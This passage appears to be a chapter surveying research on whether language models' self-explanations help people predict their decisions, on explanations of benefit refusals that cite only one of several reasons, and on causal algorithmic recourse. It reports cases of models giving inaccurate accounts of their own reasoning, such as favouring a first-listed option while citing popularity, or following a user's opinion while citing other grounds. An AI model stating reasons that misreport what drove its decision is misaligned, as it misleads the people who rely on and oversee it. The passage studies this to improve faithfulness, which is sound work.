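All of those predictors were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested people. The 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no general-knowledge question and predicted its answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it.

The accuracy of participants' predictions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain is about 14 more correct answers in 700, which chance could explain. An explanation that raises confidence this much without much improving accuracy is worse than none for someone about to change a treatment or a policy, because it removes a reason to check.

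The participants' notes show that explanations helped when they stated a criterion participants could apply directly to the second question. Other explanations contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the second answer. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous, and dropped a correct prediction.

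Language models in the same study gained far more, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered. Gains measured with language models are therefore weak evidence of how much a clinician or recruiter would gain.

### Quoted evidence, fluent rewrites and the model's own reasoning

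A second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compares self-explanations with computed and narrated ones. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question on the same passage. For the computed explanations, an algorithm altered parts of the passage to find those that most affected the answer, then quoted them in a fixed template. For the narrated explanations, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the algorithm's findings as a fluent sentence. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

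| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed: most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Computed: most influential word or phrase, quoted | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Narrated: fluent rewrite of the computed findings | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Self-explanation: step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

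Quoting the evidence helped much more than rewriting it. The borrower's letter rewrites the evidence, so a bank that wants customers to understand its scoring system might do better to quote the relevant entries from their records.

Step-by-step reasoning improved predictions the most, but much of the improvement came from the information it gave about the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, about three quarters as much.

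Reasoning does not always have an advantage over a later explanation. When Mayne and colleagues compared the two for Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users gave higher normalised gains than the reasoning, which was about five times as long. The earlier study by Hong and Roth found almost no difference.

### Unusual behaviour in real conversations

Patient records and employee profiles have a fixed list of features, so an explanation can name the important ones, but most requests to a language model have no such list. Karvonen and colleagues took prompts mainly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had other models answer them. An investigating model looked for unexpected behaviour in the answers, then ran 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each to test whether the behaviour changed. Predictors later had to say whether a particular edit had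 changed the behaviour. Edits with no effect were hard to rule out because the investigating model had chosen them as plausible ways to change it.

Explanations from models without special training did not improve predictions over the transcript alone, either for Qwen3-8B or the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, with any of the five predictors. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from Mayne and colleagues' positive one because their task involved mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended prompts.

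In one of their cases, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model chose it in 30 of 30 runs, and the stated reason was the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model chose it in 4 of 30 runs. A model that shortlists job applicants could likewise favour the first name on the list and give the applicant's experience as the reason. A recruiter who then gave more weight to experience would not correct the preference for the first name.

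Computed explanations did no better on this task. The researchers tried three tools that read a model's internal activations, and none improved predictions. Their output often described both the edited feature and the behaviour but rarely connected them. One tool's output stated a causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit had changed the behaviour.

### Whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

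If models have private knowledge of how they decide, it is worth asking the model itself rather than an outside analyst. Researchers disagree about whether models have this knowledge, partly because they test for it in different ways.

One method trains two models on the same records of how one of them behaves. If that model then predicts its own behaviour better than the other does, it must be drawing on something the records lack. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Binder and colleagues found such an advantage when models predicted their answers to hypothetical questions. It also reports the objection that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. The researchers who raised this objection found no further advantage after accounting for resemblance.

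The method has also given conflicting results. Karvonen and colleagues used it and found no sign of inside knowledge in Qwen3-8B or Llama 3.1 8B. They note that Li and colleagues found an advantage with the same two models on the narrower task of predicting whether a hint planted in the prompt had changed the answer. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that it needs more training data to appear on a broader task.

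Mayne and colleagues used a test that needs no training, in which they replaced each model's explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. In the sales employee example, the swap changed all five predictors' answers from right to wrong. On average, the effect was much smaller. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. In every family, the models' own explanations produced the larger gain, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points.

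So explanations by models that had not made the decision provided about nine tenths of the benefit. The remaining tenth could arise without self-observation. A model that has learned to associate short tenure with leaving will use tenure when it predicts and mention it when it explains, without inspecting its own processing. Lindsey interprets the evidence similarly, arguing that models have special access to the concepts they have learned, but that these experiments do not show that models are aware of their own reasoning.

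Other recent work suggests that an outside model can analyse a model's behaviour at least as well as the model itself can. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways. When they were given a record of their past behaviour, their predictions correlated at 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, reached 0.28. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) had Llama and Qwen models explain each other's behaviour and found no consistent advantage for a model explaining itself. The explainer's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining its own behaviour.

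A hospital or employer with a log of past decisions would therefore do better to have a capable analyst, human or machine, study the log. Someone with only one case should still ask the model that decided it, since its explanation is slightly more informative than one from another source.

### Training models to explain themselves better

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned the simulatability test into a training method. They added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. They then rewarded the model for reasoning that let a second model predict what the first would have answered without the cue. They wanted the reasoning to reveal the cue's influence, whether or not the model kept following it.

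Before training, the second model detected 12% of the answers that a cue had changed on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%. On a general-knowledge exam, a score combining detection and false alarms rose by about 35 points. In one example, the user thought that eating a husband's last donut was no big deal. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's view and agreed, but gave other grounds for its answer. After training, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate, but wrote that it would change its answer to match the user's opinion.

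The improvement was much smaller on ordinary related questions, at about 2 points. On two of the datasets, the models' answers became easier to predict, but their reasoning helped prediction no more than before. Training on cues did not improve performance on ordinary questions, nor did training on ordinary questions improve performance on cues. Training on cues also did little for cues that argued against an answer, raising the combined score from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues that argued for one. This weaker result may be relevant to credit and hiring, since reasons for refusing a loan or rejecting a candidate also argue against an option, although a planted remark is very different from a debt or an employment gap.

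Karvonen and colleagues taught models to judge whether a specific edit mattered, and also trained them to write full explanations. These explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate than they were with the transcript alone. The explanations included confident claims about specific edits, and these were often wrong. Precise, testable claims may make an explanation look more trustworthy than a vague one, but the precision is useful only if someone tests the claims.

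### An average gain and a single decision

For a decision about one person, predictors' accuracy after reading the explanation is more informative than the normalised gain. For GPT-5.2, this accuracy was 82%, so predictors were still wrong about 18% of the time, and nothing in an individual explanation shows whether the prediction based on it is wrong. A normalised gain of 35% does not mean that an explanation is right 35% of the time, or that acting on it has a 35% chance of success.

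A model's stated confidence is a slight clue to how well its explanation predicts its behaviour. In Mayne and colleagues' data, Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised prediction accuracy by 16.8 points when it reported high confidence and by 8.9 when it reported medium confidence. The other proprietary models showed the same pattern, but the smaller open models did not. High confidence did not make a model's answer more likely to be correct.

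These figures also apply only to cases that closely resemble the original. For Qwen3-32B, the normalised gain fell when more features were allowed to differ. The figures measure how well someone can predict the model's answers, and those answers may be wrong. GPT-5.2, for example, classified only about 57% of the heart-disease records correctly.

A clinician with one patient and access to the model can run the altered case instead of predicting the result. The average gain in prediction accuracy is more useful for choosing between models, or for deciding whether staff should see explanations at all. A recruiter who wants to change a rule can measure the gain on her own applicants. She takes 100 past applications similar to those the rule will affect and predicts the model's decision on each, first without the stated reason and then with it. She then runs the model and counts the correct predictions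 in each round. With 100 applications, the standard error of each accuracy figure is at most five percentage points, which is small enough to show when a reason predicts the model's decision for the candidate she read about but not for most of the others.

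## When a correct reason is not enough because several reasons apply

A family applies for public housing in the United States. Its income is low enough, but its savings and other assets exceed the limit, and it also owns a home it could live in. Either the excess assets or the home is enough for a refusal. The agency refuses the application, and a language model's explanation mentions only the assets. The family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, but the agency refuses it because of the home.

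*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* by Arunkumar V. uses this as its main example. The family is invented, but Gemma-4-12B actually wrote the explanation, from a prompt that gave it the rules and the application and so contained everything that determined the outcome. This narrated explanation is true and cites the right regulation, but a family that acted on it would still fail.

Both bars exist in US law. The federal regulation *Restriction on assistance to families based on assets* (eCFR) excludes families from assistance if their net assets exceed $100,000, adjusted yearly for inflation. It separately excludes families who own a suitable home, with exceptions such as a home they are already offering for sale. The asset limit for 2026 is $105,574, according to a table from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). HUD will enforce full compliance with the law behind both bars at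 most public housing agencies from January 1, 2027, according to its *Notice PIH 2026-15* (2026).

The eCFR's *Subpart B—Admission* requires an agency to promptly tell a refused applicant "the basis" for its decision, but does not specify whether that means every ground. The agency must also offer an informal hearing to applicants who ask for one, and they could use it to find out whether there are other grounds for refusing them.

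### Recourse validity

An explanation has recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision on the same request. The request has to stay the same because advice to apply for a different kind of aid doesn't help a student who wants a Pell grant (a federal grant for undergraduates).

Whether an explanation passes depends on how many reasons the refusal has and whether they overlap. A reason here is a set of facts that guarantees refusal of this request, whatever the applicant's other facts are, and that would no longer do so without any one of its members. Call the reasons *R*₁ to *R*ₖ, and let *C* be the facts the explanation cites, leaving out any that define the request. Provided that the request alone does not guarantee refusal,

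$$\text{the explanation is recourse-valid} \iff C \cap R_i \neq \varnothing \ \text{ for every } i = 1, \dots, k$$

The cited facts must include at least one fact from every reason. If they miss a reason entirely, that reason stays complete even when the applicant changes all of the cited facts, so the refusal stands. If they include a fact from every reason, the remaining facts don't contain a complete reason and can't guarantee a refusal, so some new values for the cited facts must lead to approval.

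The family was refused for two reasons that don't overlap, *R*₁ = {assets} and *R*₂ = {home}. Each is enough for a refusal, so changing only the assets or only the home would not reverse the decision. The explanation has to cite both.

The result is different when the reasons share a fact. Suppose a college fund refuses part-time students who have savings, and also those who live abroad. An applicant who studies part-time, has savings and lives abroad has the reasons *R*₁ = {part-time, savings} and *R*₂ = {part-time, abroad}. An explanation that gives all of *R*₁ but omits *R*₂ is recourse-valid, because switching to full-time study would remove both reasons. But if she spent her savings instead, the fund would still refuse her for studying part-time and living abroad. Recourse validity requires only that some change to the cited facts would work, so it overstates how often people who act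 on an explanation will succeed.

The rules alone determine which situation an applicant is in, so an agency can identify it before a model writes any explanation. Logicians call a set that shares at least one element with every set in a collection a hitting set. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) used hitting sets to link the reasons for a decision to the changes that would reverse it, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces the idea to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosis. The 2022 paper also gives the result that a fact belongs to some reason exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of changes that would reverse the decision. This clarifies what went wrong for the family. The assets were part of the solution, but the explanation left out the other part.

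In scoring systems, one factor can often offset others. At the borrower's bank, a high enough income makes up for any amount of debt, so a single change can be enough even when several facts count against her. Under the housing rules, nothing offsets the family's home, which disqualifies them however poor they are otherwise.

### How often one reason falls short

Arunkumar V converted seven sets of rules into programs. Four control access to software, including a document-sharing service and a code-hosting site. The other three cover US public housing, federal student aid and SNAP, the food assistance programme. Each program uses few enough facts that a computer can check every combination and find all the reasons for every refusal.

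In six of the seven systems, 95–100% of the refusals with two or more reasons could not be reversed by acting on only one. The exception was the code-hosting site, where the reasons all involve the user's role and acting on any one of them was always enough, as the hitting-set argument predicts.

In the benefit programmes, 2,204 of 2,292 refusals for public housing and 2,176 of 3,108 for SNAP also had more than one reason. These counts treat every combination of facts as equally likely. Among real applicants, some combinations are more common than others, and many people who would fail several rules probably never apply, so the share of actual refusals with more than one reason is unknown.

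The programs also simplify the law. The housing program treats assets and home ownership as separate facts, but under the eCFR's *Section 8 and Public Housing, and Other HUD Assisted Housing*, a home the family can legally sell generally counts towards its assets. Selling the home would remove the property bar but could leave the family with enough cash to exceed the asset limit.

### What twenty models wrote

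For each system, Arunkumar V, the paper's only author, drew 30 refusals with several reasons and 30 with one, 420 in all. Twenty models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote 141,750 explanations of these refusals under various prompts. Under the standard prompt, the models received the request, the decision and the rules, and had to write two to four sentences for an audit log. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation presented as reasons, and the program then checked whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. Arunkumar V also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and for 95% of these explanations, the hand labels and the model's labels led to the same verdict on recourse validity.

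When a refusal had several reasons, the five frontier models gave recourse-valid explanations 92–99% of the time, compared with 44–97% for open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters and 23–70% for those with 8 to 21 billion. All groups did worse as the number of reasons grew. The table gives the average share of recourse-valid explanations under the standard prompt.

| Reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Open models with reasoning on | Frontier models | Facts in the smallest working change (average) |
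|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% | 4.5 |

The last row is based on only 34 cases. The frontier models ran at low reasoning effort or, for Claude Haiku 4.5, at the default setting. When three of them wrote new explanations for these cases at high effort, their figures rose from 76% to 93% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 88% for GPT-6 Luna, but only to 78% for Haiku.

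Four of the open models did much better with reasoning, scoring between 89% and 99%, compared with between 40% and 77% without it (or, for gpt-oss-20b, with little of it). Mayne and colleagues had found no such benefit when models wrote counterfactuals for their own decisions. A likely explanation is that a model can check an application against written rules one by one, whereas nobody has written down the points at which its own decisions change.

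Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 97% to 58% when it wasn't given the rules, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. This matters for people who ask a chatbot about a refusal. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), participants discussing SNAP saw language models as a way to find out what went wrong with a denied application and then appeal or reapply. If someone pastes in only the decision and her own details, the chatbot has about as much information as Gemma had without the rules, unless it looks them up.

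### Why checking the reasons does not reveal the problem

An agency might have staff or software check that each explanation gives a true reason. Arunkumar V measured how well this check predicts recourse validity using AUROC, the probability that the check scores a randomly chosen explanation with valid recourse above a randomly chosen one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The check had an AUROC of 0.93 for a small open model's explanations of refusals with a single reason, but 0.49 across all 20 models for refusals with several reasons.

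Of the 17,859 explanations that covered at least one reason in full, 37% offered no change that could work. Explanations that covered exactly one reason in full were recourse-valid 49% of the time, compared with 48% for those that covered none. An explanation that covers no reason in full can still be recourse-valid if it cites one fact from each reason. The number of facts an explanation cited predicted recourse validity better than their correctness did, with an AUROC of 0.75.

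Language models acting as judges had the same difficulty when Arunkumar V asked them to rate the correctness of explanations. Three judges rated 84–89% of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings predicted recourse validity with AUROCs of only 0.56–0.62. Getting a useful verdict requires asking whether the request would succeed if the person changed all the facts named as reasons and nothing else. On that question GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. An agency would therefore have to test a judge against the rules before relying on it, and if it can run the rules, it can check the explanations without a judge.

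*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found a similar problem with correct decisions. Six models decided cases under written rules and justified their decisions. On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions came with incomplete or inconsistent grounds. In one example, a model correctly rejected a claim but cited a missed deadline, although the claimant had a valid waiver and the actual reason to reject the claim was a lack of coverage. The best of 17 existing evaluators separated complete from incomplete justifications with an AUROC of 0.58. However, completeness is a stricter requirement than recourse validity. In Arunkumar V's data, 23% of the recourse-valid explanations were incomplete.

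When several reasons are each sufficient, testing a self-explanation by removing one factor at a time can miss them all. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) combined this kind of test with a second one. Eight models or model settings matched 100 invented clients with financial advisers and named the three client details that had influenced them most. The researchers changed each detail on its own to see whether the recommendation changed, then showed each detail with the other 17 hidden to see whether the recommendation stayed the same.

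If a detail preserves the decision by itself, but removing it doesn't change the decision, that suggests there is a second sufficient reason. The models' own lists of details were unreliable on both tests. In about 58% of responses, the model left out at least one detail that scored higher than one it named. With GPT-5.4, more reasoning reduced such omissions on the second test from 76% to 40%.

### Getting every reason into the explanation

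Arunkumar V found that asking three small models to name every rule that caused the refusal helped a great deal. The most natural request, to tell the person exactly what would need to change, did not help. The table shows the share of explanations that were recourse-valid when a refusal had several reasons.

| What the prompt asked for or supplied | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
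| Short note for the audit log | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| What the person would need to change | 34% | 25% | 29% |
| Explanation for the applicant, at any length | 59% | 37% | 53% |
| Every rule that caused the refusal | 79% | 84% | 55% |
| Smallest working change, supplied by the program | 90% | 79% | 58% |
| Every reason, supplied by the program | 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

Asking the models for every rule raised the scores of all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by between 14 and 61 percentage points. The frontier models gained at most 5 points because they had little room to improve. The small models cited 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3, and for most of these models a larger share of the cited facts had nothing to do with the refusal. A family that reads such a list might spend effort on changing something that did not cause the refusal. Combining this request with reasoning brought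 Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b to 97–98%, and to 84–90% on cases with four or more reasons.

Most of the benefit of writing for the applicant came from dropping the length limit. When the three models in the table were limited to two to four sentences, addressing the applicant changed their scores by no more than 4 points. Guidance for US lenders treats four reasons as a sensible maximum, and applying a limit like that strictly can also leave out an independent ground for the decision.

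Asking a second model may not reveal the missing reason. A separate test used 100 blocked requests to an invented software gateway. When Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B gave only one reason for a block, any two of them favoured the same reason in 73–82% of the cases where they could be compared, against about 40% expected by chance. They tended to pick striking reasons, such as an intern exporting financial records in bulk, over reasons that involved fewer facts.

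The safest arrangement is for the agency's program to compute every reason and for the model only to put them into words, which produced the best results for all three models. Giving the model only the smallest set of changes that would work was less reliable, because if the model leaves one out, making the others will usually not be enough. In access control, however, a list of every obstacle also helps an intruder. For benefits, Arunkumar V recommends that explanations name every reason or at least state that more than one applies.

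### Following the advice as written

An explanation can cite the right facts and still recommend the wrong change, as the part-time student's case showed. Arunkumar V tested this by having a model extract the changes each explanation proposed. The program then made exactly those changes and decided the request again.

When the three small models had to state what the person would need to change, 81–86% of their explanations proposed something specific enough to test. Although 25–34% of explanations were recourse-valid, only 17–21% proposed changes that got the request approved. The proposed changes worked only 59–64% of the time when the explanation was recourse-valid, and at most 2% of the time when it was not. Supplying the smallest working change raised the overall success rate to 30–69%.

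These three models are weak by current standards, but stronger ones also fell short. Thirteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, wrote explanations for the applicant with no length limit. Depending on the model, the advice worked as written in 8–56% of explanations, while 37–95% were recourse-valid. The prompt asked only why the request had failed, so some explanations may have given the reasons without proposing a full set of changes. Nobody checked by hand how accurately the reading model had identified the proposed changes, so the 8–56% range is less certain than the figures for recourse validity.

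Arunkumar V used six small language models, rather than people, as readers. The models were given plain-language refusals whose reasons had no facts in common, and were asked which facts they would change. They chose changes that addressed every reason in 1–4% of trials when they read only one correct reason, and in 11–96%, depending on the model, when they read all of them. A human applicant might do better by asking the agency whether there were other reasons for the refusal, but an explanation that gives one true reason offers little hint that there might be others.

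## From changing an input to taking an action in the world

So far, changing an input has meant typing a different value into a form and running the model again. An evaluator can lower the borrower's debt to £8,000 and leave everything else as it was. To actually reduce her debt, the borrower has to find the money, and how she gets it may change other entries on the form. She can't change some entries, such as her age. Her score may also rise without her becoming more likely to repay.

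### Which inputs a person can change

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change the decision of a fixed model by altering actionable inputs. Income is actionable, and age is immutable. A doctorate is conditionally immutable, because people can gain one but not lose it. For models that add up weighted inputs, the paper's method finds the easiest permitted change that flips the decision, or proves that no permitted change can flip it.

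Researchers have found that routine choices by developers can remove recourse. Using data about 30,000 credit card customers, they trained several models with increasingly strong penalties for using many inputs. Accuracy hardly changed, but under the stronger penalties, some people who were refused could no longer reverse the decision through any permitted change. The cause was an input recording whether the person had ever defaulted on a loan. Replacing "ever" with "recently" would let people recover from a default.

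A change that the rules permit can still be bad advice. One list of changes in the paper, for a 28-year-old, included having one payment 60–89 days late instead of none. The rules allowed this because the number of late payments can go up.

Barocas and colleagues identified four assumptions behind advice of this kind: that a change in an input corresponds to a clear action, that different inputs can be put on a common scale using the spread of the training data, that the advice affects nothing else in the person's life, and that the model is stable, has only two outcomes and always responds in the same direction when an input increases. All four can fail in ordinary cases. An applicant who is told that more time in her job would help may need the health insurance that another employer offers. Someone who wants a loan only at a low interest rate may be told how to qualify for one at a high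 rate.

Inputs also change without anyone acting on them directly. Karimi and colleagues therefore separate actionable inputs, such as a bank balance, from those that are mutable but not actionable, such as a credit score. People can't set their own credit score, but it changes when they pay off a credit card. Advice that accounts for these indirect changes needs a description of which variables affect which others.

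### A causal model of the borrower

A structural causal model provides that description. It has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value from its direct causes and a background term for everything else. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

The bank scores our borrower's income of £30,000, debt of £12,000 and two years in the job at 30 − 24 + 6 = 12, eight points short of a pass. Suppose that people who earn more use part of the money to pay down debt, according to this invented equation (in thousands of pounds):

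debt = 25 − 0.5 × income + *u*

The term *u* covers everything else that affects her debt, such as rent or a car repair. Working out what a £4,000 raise would do takes three steps:

1. **Abduction:** infer her background term from what the bank already knows. Since 12 = 25 − 15 + *u*, her *u* is 2.
2. **Action:** set her income to 34, whatever determined it before.
3. **Prediction:** calculate what follows. Her debt becomes 25 − 17 + 2 = 10.

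Her new score is 34 − 20 + 6 = 20, and the bank approves the loan. Editing the income field alone would have suggested that she needed £38,000. The effect runs in one direction only, so paying off £4,000 of debt would not change her salary.

How long she waits for the raise also affects how large it must be. If it takes a year to arrive, her extra year in the job adds three points, so a raise of £2,500 is enough. Barocas and colleagues make the same point about an applicant who waits for a pay review.

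### Three methods and what each would tell her

Three methods of choosing a recommendation differ in what they require of it. Let *x* be her present inputs and *f* the bank's decision, with 1 for approval. *Y* is the real outcome, with 1 if she would repay. Carrying out an action *a* is written do(*a*), and *X*ᵃ and *Y*ᵃ are her inputs and outcome afterwards. The function *c* measures effort, and *t* is the probability of success that the method must reach. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* sets out the three objectives in essentially this form:

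$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Nearest counterfactual:}\quad & \min_{x'} \; c(x,x') && \text{subject to } f(x')=1\\
\text{Causal recourse:}\quad & \min_{a} \; c(x,a) && \text{subject to } P\big(f(X^{a})=1 \mid x, \mathrm{do}(a)\big)\ge t\\
\text{Improvement-focused:}\quad & \min_{a} \; c(x,a) && \text{subject to } P\big(Y^{a}=1 \mid x, \mathrm{do}(a)\big)\ge t
\end{aligned}
$$

The nearest counterfactual treats inputs as independent. Causal recourse, which Karimi and colleagues proposed, accounts for how changing one input can affect others, but its goal is still to change the bank's decision. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* presents a version whose goal is to improve the real outcome.

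To compare them, suppose the borrower now has a 50% chance of repaying the new loan. Each extra £1,000 of income adds 4 percentage points to that chance, and each £1,000 reduction in her total debt adds 2. Effort is the distance used earlier, with typical spreads of £8,000 for income and £5,000 for debt. She can also take the unrecorded £4,000 loan from her brother, which takes an effort of only 0.1 to arrange.

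| Action | Debt on file | Total debt | Score | Chance of repaying | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £12,000 | £12,000 | 12 | 50% | 0 |
| Move £4,000 of debt to her brother | £8,000 | £12,000 | 20 | 50% | 0.1 |
| Pay off £4,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 | 20 | 58% | 0.8 |
| Get a £4,000 raise | £10,000 | £10,000 | 20 | 70% | 0.5 |
| Get an £8,000 raise | £8,000 | £8,000 | 28 | 90% | 1.0 |

The nearest counterfactual is still a debt of £8,000. She can reach that figure by paying off debt or by moving it to her brother, and the explanation doesn't distinguish between the two.

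If her brother has no money to lend, causal recourse recommends the £4,000 raise, which takes less effort than paying off debt because the raise also reduces her debt. If he can lend her money, it recommends borrowing from him. The method accounts only for causes that affect the bank's inputs, and its objective does not include repayment.

If the target is a 90% chance of repaying, the improvement-focused method recommends the £8,000 raise. Borrowing from her brother would not help her reach that target, and even clearing all £12,000 of her debt would bring her chance of repaying only to 74%.

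The brother's loan is gaming rather than improvement, because it raises her score by eight points without making her more likely to repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. In medicine, the corresponding mistake is to treat a symptom that the model uses to detect disease. The paper on improvement-focused recourse describes a hospital that screens visitors for Covid. Cough drops may get a visitor past the screening, but only something like a vaccination lowers the risk of infection.

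The improvement-focused recommendation is twice the raise that the bank requires. With a target of 70%, it would have matched the £4,000 raise, so the recommendation depends heavily on who sets the target. The paper argues that improvement should come first, because a lender that promises approval for gaming commits itself to wrong decisions, and a lender that makes no promise may have changed its model by the time the applicant returns. This is a good argument from the lender's perspective, but a borrower who needs the money next month may reasonably prefer the smaller raise. The paper also accepts that gaming can be justified when a model is used for a morally questionable purpose.

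### What the simulations found

Karimi and colleagues compared the nearest counterfactual with causal recourse on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man whom the model classed as a risky customer, the nearest counterfactual was to be six years older. Causal recourse recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the loan. By the paper's measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 refused applicants, following the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort than causal recourse for one type of model and 65% more for another. The researchers estimated the causal equations from the same data using an assumed graph, so these figures measure the method's advantage only if that graph is right.

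Advice that ignores knock-on effects can also fail outright. In another of their examples, a farmer moves a rice field uphill to improve the yield, but the higher ground is colder and the predicted yield stays the same.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* compared all three methods on four simulated datasets, where the researchers knew the true causal model and could calculate each person's real outcome. On the three datasets where people could easily game the prediction, following the nearest counterfactual or causal recourse almost never improved the outcome. In one of these, a simulation of hiring programmers, both methods recommended only changes to the applicant's profile on the code-sharing site GitHub, such as adding more commits (saved changes to code). Employers would then have accepted applicants who were still unqualified. The improvement-focused method recommended getting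 a degree or more experience, which took more effort.

In the fourth dataset, every input was a cause of the outcome, so people had no way to game the model. Causal recourse then improved the outcome about half the time, because it was designed only to get people past a threshold of 50%. This suggests that lenders who already use causal recourse could adopt a simpler remedy by allowing only actions on causes of the real outcome.

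Improvement would be little comfort to an applicant whom the lender still refused. Suppose a lender's model gives accurate probabilities of repayment after the action, and the lender approves anyone above a threshold *t*. Among people who carry out the action, let γ be the share who would repay and η the share who get approved. The average score is then γ. Approved applicants score at most 1 and refused applicants at most *t*, so γ can be no more than η + (1 − η)*t*. Rearranging gives

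$$\eta \ge \frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}$$

With an approval threshold of 50%, an action that gives a 95% chance of repaying leads to approval at least 90% of the time. This guarantee depends on the predicted probabilities remaining accurate after people act. The paper proves that they remain accurate on average within groups of similar people if the action changes causes of the outcome and no hidden factor affects more than one of the variables.

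A lender can also change the model instead of the advice, for example by giving less weight to inputs that are easy to game. Those inputs may be good predictors, so this can make the model less accurate. Avasarala and colleagues design the model and the advice together, using a causal graph that shows how each action changes both the inputs and the real outcome. They report that on partly simulated and real credit data, this produced models that people had less incentive to game.

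### When nobody knows the causal model

These calculations all assumed that a £1,000 raise reduces the borrower's debt by £500. A real bank wouldn't know that figure, and it might not even know which inputs affect which. Causal graphs are rarely available in practice, even according to the paper on improvement-focused recourse.

More data cannot fully solve the problem. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that if an action affects other inputs, nobody can in general guarantee its result for an individual without the true equations. The proof uses two causal models that predict the same spread of values across a population, even in a randomised experiment. In the first, a variable equals a hidden number *u*, equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to *K*. In the second, the variable equals *K* − *u*. But if other evidence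 shows that a particular person's *u* is 0, the first model predicts a value of 0 for that person after the action and the second predicts *K*.

Using the nearest counterfactual doesn't avoid the difficulty, because anyone who acts on it assumes that the action will leave the other inputs unchanged. That is a causal assumption, and it is usually false.

Karimi and colleagues offer two methods that aim for a high probability of success rather than certainty. One averages over many possible equations, assuming that the background terms are additive and follow a bell curve. The other assumes nothing about the form of the equations and estimates an action's average effect among people who match the applicant on everything the action doesn't affect. Both methods add a safety margin, so the predicted result has to exceed the threshold by more when the estimate is less certain.

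The borrower can do something similar by hand. Suppose each £1,000 of extra income might reduce her debt by as little as £300. In that case, a £4,000 raise would leave her at 18.4 and the bank would refuse her again, but a £5,000 raise would still bring her to 20.

The researchers tested the methods on a simulated loan system with seven variables. When they relied on a single fitted set of straight-line equations, only 19% of the recommended actions changed the decision of a simple linear classifier. A more flexible single fit reached 41%. Averaging over equations reached 100%, and the method based on similar people reached 94%. These two methods required larger changes, 18.0% and 23.7% of an input's range respectively, compared with about 15.5% for the single fits. With a random forest making the decisions, even the single fits succeeded more than 90% of the time.

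Those success rates measure how often the prediction changed, not how often the outcome improved. Every method also received the correct causal graph, and the tests included no hidden common causes, so the results don't show how well the methods would work if a bank's graph had an arrow pointing the wrong way. The two methods protect against errors in the size and shape of an effect, provided the graph correctly shows which effects exist.

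### Proving that no action will work

Some useful questions can be answered with far less causal knowledge. For example, to show that an applicant has no way to reverse a refusal, an auditor needs only constraints that nobody would dispute, such as that age can't fall, or that a person who gains three years of account history also gets three years older.

*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a test. For each refused applicant, a program lists every combination of inputs that the constraints allow the person to reach, then runs the decision model on each one. If the model refuses them all, the applicant has no recourse.

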